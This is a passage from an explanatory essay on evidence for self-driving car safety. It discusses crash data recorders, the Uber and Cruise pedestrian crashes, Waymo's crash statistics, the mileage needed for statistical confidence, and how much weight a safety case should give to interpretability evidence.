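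The EU's minimum record would have omitted most of this. The 2022 regulation lists 17 kinds of event, such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision or a request to a remote operator. For each event, the car stores the time to within a second, its position, the software version and, "as appropriate", a reason. It doesn't have to store object classifications or predicted paths. An investigator in Tempe would have had an entry for the collision and perhaps one for late emergency braking, but nothing to show that the software had kept changing its classification of the object for five seconds.

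The UN rules may provide more data. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) describes a change to the draft technical regulation that would require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs lists the same change for a related draft. That window would have covered all of the car's detections of Herzberg, though images alone wouldn't have shown how the car classified her.

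### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's behaviour. Their findings, published in January 2024, explain why the car moved a second time. It had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so it pulled out of traffic, as its software was designed to do after a side impact, when it should have stayed where it was. Exponent traced the mistake to an inaccurate estimate of the pedestrian's position just before the impact.

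Her lower legs remained visible to a camera on the left of the car. The system detected them briefly but didn't classify or track them as part of a person. Stored images and logs show this, but may not explain why the detection didn't last. An engineer would first check the detector's raw scores. If they stayed high, the tracker dropped a good detection. If they fell, probes and edited images could help determine whether the network ever represented the legs as human.

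| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the Uber software take Herzberg for? | Log of classifications |
| Why did it lose track of her movement? | Log of predicted paths and the software's design |
| Why did it delay braking? | Planner log and the software's design |
| Why did the lidar classification keep changing? | Reruns with edited lidar data, probably activations |
| Why did the Cruise car pull over? | Log of the impact type and the software's design |
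| Could its cameras still see the pedestrian? | Stored images |
| Why didn't it keep tracking her legs? | Detector scores, then activations if the scores fell |

Cruise didn't mention the dragging in its first written reports to NHTSA, although it had video of it. Cruise staff also played video for officials without pointing out that part, and connection problems interrupted some of the showings. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. A right to copy the original recording would have helped these officials more than any explanation of the network.

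### Which records to keep

The two crashes, together with the missed red light, suggest what a maker should preserve:

1. **Sensor data.** The recording should begin at least 7 seconds before the event and continue until the car has finally stopped and someone has checked the scene. A fixed end point could cut off a second movement like the one in San Francisco.
2. **The exact model.** A version number identifies the software but doesn't let anyone run it. The maker should archive the weights, settings, maps and sensor calibration, along with hardware that can run them.
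3. **The model's state.** This includes anything carried over from earlier frames and the random seed, if the planner generates paths partly at random.
4. **Intermediate outputs.** Classifications, scores, predicted paths and rejected plans all belong here, as do detections below the reporting threshold. A log of reported objects would omit the missed red light's weak score.
5. **Interventions.** The log should cover braking by a safety layer, any delay or suppression of it, driver takeovers, and remote assistants' questions and answers with their times.
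6. **Some activations.** A few layers from a few frames let an investigator check that a rerun matches what the car computed on the road.

CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that retaining too much data would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design. This is a strong argument against recording every activation. A network with 30 layers, 252 image patches and 2,048 numbers per patch, similar in size to those that Tao and colleagues examined, produces about 15 million numbers per frame. At two bytes per number and ten frames a second, that comes to 1.1 terabytes an hour.

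The argument is much weaker for short recordings around an event. Fourteen seconds of those activations take up 4.3 gigabytes. Uncompressed images from eight five-megapixel cameras at the same frame rate take up about 17 gigabytes, though compression would shrink them considerably. If the maker can reproduce a run exactly, it needs to store only enough activations to check that the reproduction matches the original.

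Choosing what triggers a recording is harder, because a car that runs a red light without hitting anything, or passes a school bus, may not produce any event on the EU's list. A recorder that saves data only when a listed event occurs would then keep nothing. Intermediate outputs are small enough to keep for longer. A list of 100 objects at 200 bytes each, saved ten times a second, takes up 0.72 gigabytes an hour, so an ordinary storage drive could hold several weeks of driving. An investigator could then follow up a complaint that arrives days later.

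Makers have good reason to protect a network's weights as trade secrets, because anyone with a copy can run the network. The EU's arrangement for confidential analysis could work for models too. The maker would keep the weights, and investigators would bring their own edited images and watch the network run on the maker's premises. To prevent the maker from substituting a different model, the authority could keep a cryptographic fingerprint of every released version and check the model against it before the test. Camera images show passers-by who never agreed to be recorded, so access to them should be limited to the investigation.

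Access is harder still when a carmaker buys its perception network from a supplier. Britain has raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, which would spare suppliers repeated assessments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the British paper, a supplier might then withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear. The purchase contract should therefore give the carmaker the right to rerun the network and to let investigators rerun it.

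## How much weight internal evidence should carry in a safety case

A maker uses a safety case to convince people that a car is safe before a crash, whereas logs and recordings help investigators afterwards. The maker can build the case from crash statistics, simulations, detector scores and studies of the network's features, and the assessor has to decide how much weight to give each.

### One claim and the evidence for it

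Nobody can test the claim "the car detects pedestrians at night well enough" until someone specifies which streets and weather it covers and what "well enough" means. At 50 km/h, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 19 metres to stop. A testable version of the claim might be that perception reports a pedestrian in the car's path at least 19 metres away in all but one in 10,000 encounters. The maker also has to justify the one-in-10,000 limit. Waymo says that in its own safety case it breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and assesses the evidence against them before release.

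| Evidence | What it could show | What the maker still has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Road records | The car injures fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do | That the record applies to the current software, and to night driving |
| Simulation | The car stops in thousands of staged night crossings | That simulated darkness affects the sensors as real darkness does |
| Component tests | The detector finds the pedestrians in labelled night recordings | That the recordings and labels include the hard cases |
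| Internal analysis | The detector relies on the person and not, say, on a lit crossing | That the finding survives controlled experiments |

A component test would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss to support a miss rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Even then, if the people who label the images can't see a pedestrian in a dark coat, they won't label her, and if the detector also misses her, the test results won't include that miss.

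Simulation can cover situations too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But such a result is not evidence about detection if the simulator gives the planner a ready-made list of objects.

### Judging the car by what it does

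There is a good case for giving internal analysis no weight. Safety depends on outcomes, and if the car stops, a pedestrian is equally safe whether the network recognised her legs or her outline. Examiners license human drivers based on how they drive, without analysing how their brains work. Explanations can also mislead. Some heat maps meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network hardly change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

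Waiting for better explanations can also cause harm. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

This argument depends on good outcome data, which exist for one company, Waymo. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made another, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Both comparisons exclude freeways.

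| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Human baseline | Police-reported crashes in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, over 222 billion miles |
| Adjustment for unreported crashes | Raises the human injury rate | Counts only Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would report |
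| All such crashes | Not the focus | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | No separate comparison |

Teoh and colleagues are independent of Waymo, but they had to use the company's mileage and crash descriptions. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) finds no standard way to compare companies' safety claims.

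The human baseline is the least certain part of the comparison, but the choices behind it can't account for all of Waymo's advantage. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a baseline of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues find 1.27 across the wider urban area. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the first comparison and 76% fewer in the second. Across all its cities, dropping the adjustment for unreported injuries would lower Waymo's 82% advantage to about 74%.

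Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also down, by 82%.

The records are much weaker evidence for the claim about pedestrians at night. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected from its baseline. Allowing for chance in so small a count, the reduction is probably between 84% and 97%. But Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

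Teoh and colleagues found only one pedestrian crash. In their data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage broken down by lighting conditions, nobody can tell whether the cars do worse in the dark or drive more after sunset.

### How many miles would settle it?

Traffic deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles is a small sample for estimating a death rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than a benchmark.

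Let F be the chance of a death in one mile. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the record has to be so long that a fleet with death rate F would achieve it only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / F

The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. Newer rates change this only a little:

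- For 2025, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.10, which requires 272 million miles.
- For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02, which requires 294 million.
- For the same six months, the National Safety Council gives 1.12 in NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, which requires 267 million.

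Waymo's mileage is close to these totals, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two by 127 million miles, though Waymo's cars were not directly responsible for either. With two deaths, the 3.00 in the formula becomes 6.30, and the required mileage at NHTSA's latest rate rises to about 617 million miles.

Zipper quotes Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, who calculates from Waymo's mileage and deaths that its death rate is higher than the average American driver's. But two deaths in 127 million miles are compatible with any true rate from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, so the comparison is hardly evidence either way.

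The calculation also mixes units. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person. The rate in national statistics would be one death in 200 miles, but the rate for each car would be one in 100. Waymo warns against the same mistake when comparing crash rates.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers usually takes longer than showing that it is no worse. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ the fleet's, Kalra and Paddock's formula for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

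n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

Compared with the 2013 death rate, a fleet with 20% fewer deaths would have to drive about 11 billion miles to show the improvement. If it halved the death rate, it would need roughly 1.1 billion. Zipper cites Philip Koopman's estimate that clear comparisons will be possible at about 2 billion miles. Waymo agrees that it hasn't yet driven enough miles to judge deaths separately.

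The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* argues against Zipper that the risk of serious crashes is 80% to 90% lower with Waymo. The evidence supports The Argument on serious crashes, at least for Waymo on city streets, but Zipper's caution is justified if we consider only deaths.

### A new release or a new city

All these calculations treat the miles as if one unchanging driver had driven them. Waymo combines every software version in its comparison, because splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it can hide a bad release.

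Suppose a fleet has driven 250 million miles with 0.01 serious crashes per million miles. A new release then drives 20 million miles at a rate of 0.21, which equals Waymo's human baseline and is 21 times the fleet's earlier rate. The combined rate is about 0.025, still 88% below the baseline.

Koopman therefore wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. By the same formula as for deaths, a new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it matches the old rate of 0.01 would take 300 million such miles, far more than a company could drive between updates.

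Resetting the mileage count to zero after an update seems too strict if the update changes only how the car parks. But counting all earlier miles in full is too lenient, because a new release can introduce dangerous behavior, as when one led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses. An assessor could count each old mile as a fraction w of a new one, but w depends on what the update changed and can't be worked out from the old mileage. Waymo says it tests every candidate release separately before approving it.

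A new city raises the same problem. In Waymo's comparison, the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. None of the cities gets much snow, so the record provides almost no evidence of how well the cars detect pedestrians in snow. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan also points out in Zipper's article that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less.

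### The case for looking inside

The comparison with a driving licence has limits. An examiner can infer a lot from a short test because the candidate has the same kind of eyes and brain as millions of other drivers. The examiner doesn't need to check whether the candidate recognises pedestrians only near street lamps, as a network might. Licensing authorities also check some of the abilities that driving depends on, such as eyesight, and may restrict people with epilepsy even if they drove perfectly in the test. A flaw in a network's perception also affects the whole fleet, rather than the one car a person is driving.

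Internal evidence matters most when good results depend on conditions that could change. Suppose a detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians near street lamps at night, but only 80% of those in unlit places. In a city where 2% of night-time pedestrians are in unlit places, it misses 0.5% of all night-time pedestrians. In a city where the share is 20%, the same detector misses 4.1%, about eight times the rate.

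An engineer could find this fault without examining the network's internals by sorting the test results by lighting, but somebody has to think of sorting them that way. If a dictionary feature responds to pools of lamplight and removing it lowers the pedestrian score, the engineer knows which test to run next to measure how bad the problem is.

Internal analysis may also help an assessor decide how much evidence from an old network still counts after retraining. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite a warning that repeated training on the same data can give different results. If the lamplight feature had no effect in the old network but a strong one in the new network, the assessor should give the old network's night-time miles little weight. It is riskier to conclude that the old miles still count because the features match, since two networks can agree on every feature the engineer checked and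 differ elsewhere.

### Interpretable models or well-tested ones

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that explaining an opaque model is the wrong goal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would compute the same thing as the model, and nobody would need the model. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

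Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, especially for data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as a person's age and number of previous offences. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well.

The philosopher Alex John London gives the opposing view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that careful validation of a system's accuracy matters more than an explanation of how it works, particularly where people's theories of the underlying causes are often wrong. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. But a driving network changes every few weeks, so its old test results may not stay relevant the way trials of an unchanging drug do.

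Atakishiyev and colleagues report that engineers generally expect such a trade-off between modular and end-to-end driving systems, but experimental results are mixed. CW-Net's named concepts changed Motional's driving scores by less than 1%, but its successor CCW-Net copied expert steering much less exactly in a racing game. Both started from information that was already easier to interpret than pixels, the kind of input for which Rudin's argument is strongest. Nobody has shown that a fully interpretable network can match an opaque one at finding a dark coat in a noisy camera image.

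The road record counts against a strong trade-off between readability and safety. Waymo, which has the best public evidence of safety, keeps readable objects and road elements alongside its learned vectors. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's cars also have lidar and separate checks on the planned path, and the makers of more unified systems haven't published comparable data. A maker that says readable outputs would make its car less safe should therefore have to show results with and without them. Rudin's rule is sensible for parts where readable designs already perform as well, such as safety envelopes and some planners. For camera perception, the safety case has to rely mostly on extensive testing.

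### When an explanation earns too much trust

An explanation can make people trust a system more without helping them notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct.

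Neither experiment involved driving, for which there is less evidence. IIHS warns that many drivers already trust partial automation too much. People who saw CW-Net's explanations predicted the car's behaviour better, so a display can help. A separate test is needed to show whether a display also makes drivers slower to intervene when it is wrong.

Overall accuracy can improve even when explanations lead reviewers to accept more dangerous paths. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 planned paths, of which 100 are dangerous. Without explanations, they accept 90% of the safe paths and 50 of the dangerous ones. With explanations, they accept 96% of the safe paths and 70 of the dangerous ones. Their share of correct judgments rises from 89.6% to 95.3%, but they accept 40% more dangerous paths. Anyone testing a display should report accepted dangerous paths and rejected safe paths separately.

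Assessors can be fooled in the same way. A safety case full of plausible heat maps may seem thorough even if the maps prove nothing. One remedy is to mix in maps from a network with random weights. If the assessors can't pick these out, they shouldn't treat the real ones as evidence.

### A rule for use

Internal evidence should usually count for more when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't. Suppose 10% of candidate networks have a serious hidden fault, and an internal check raises an alarm for 40% of the faulty networks and 10% of the sound ones. An alarm then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 31%, while the absence of one lowers it only to 7%. These numbers are invented, but the real pattern is probably similar because current methods miss so much.

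A controlled experiment on the system's internals can disprove a specific claim about how it works. If the detector stops finding pedestrians when the lamplight feature is removed, the maker can't claim that detection works independently of street lighting. The assessor should then withhold approval for unlit streets until tests there show that the car is safe. Such a fault can turn out to be harmless, for example because lidar catches every pedestrian that the camera misses.

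Internal evidence can help the maker choose tests, confirm that a repair removed the intended fault, and argue that results from an earlier release still apply. It should count only if the effect of editing the model's internals holds on new recordings and is larger than the effect of random edits of the same size. Even then, the maker has to rerun the behavioural tests.

Internal evidence, such as features, probes and heat maps, cannot show on its own that a car misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, or that it has no unknown faults. An assessor can check whether a safety case relies too heavily on internal evidence by crossing all of it out. If the remaining evidence does not support the claimed failure rate, the maker needs more tests of the car's behaviour.
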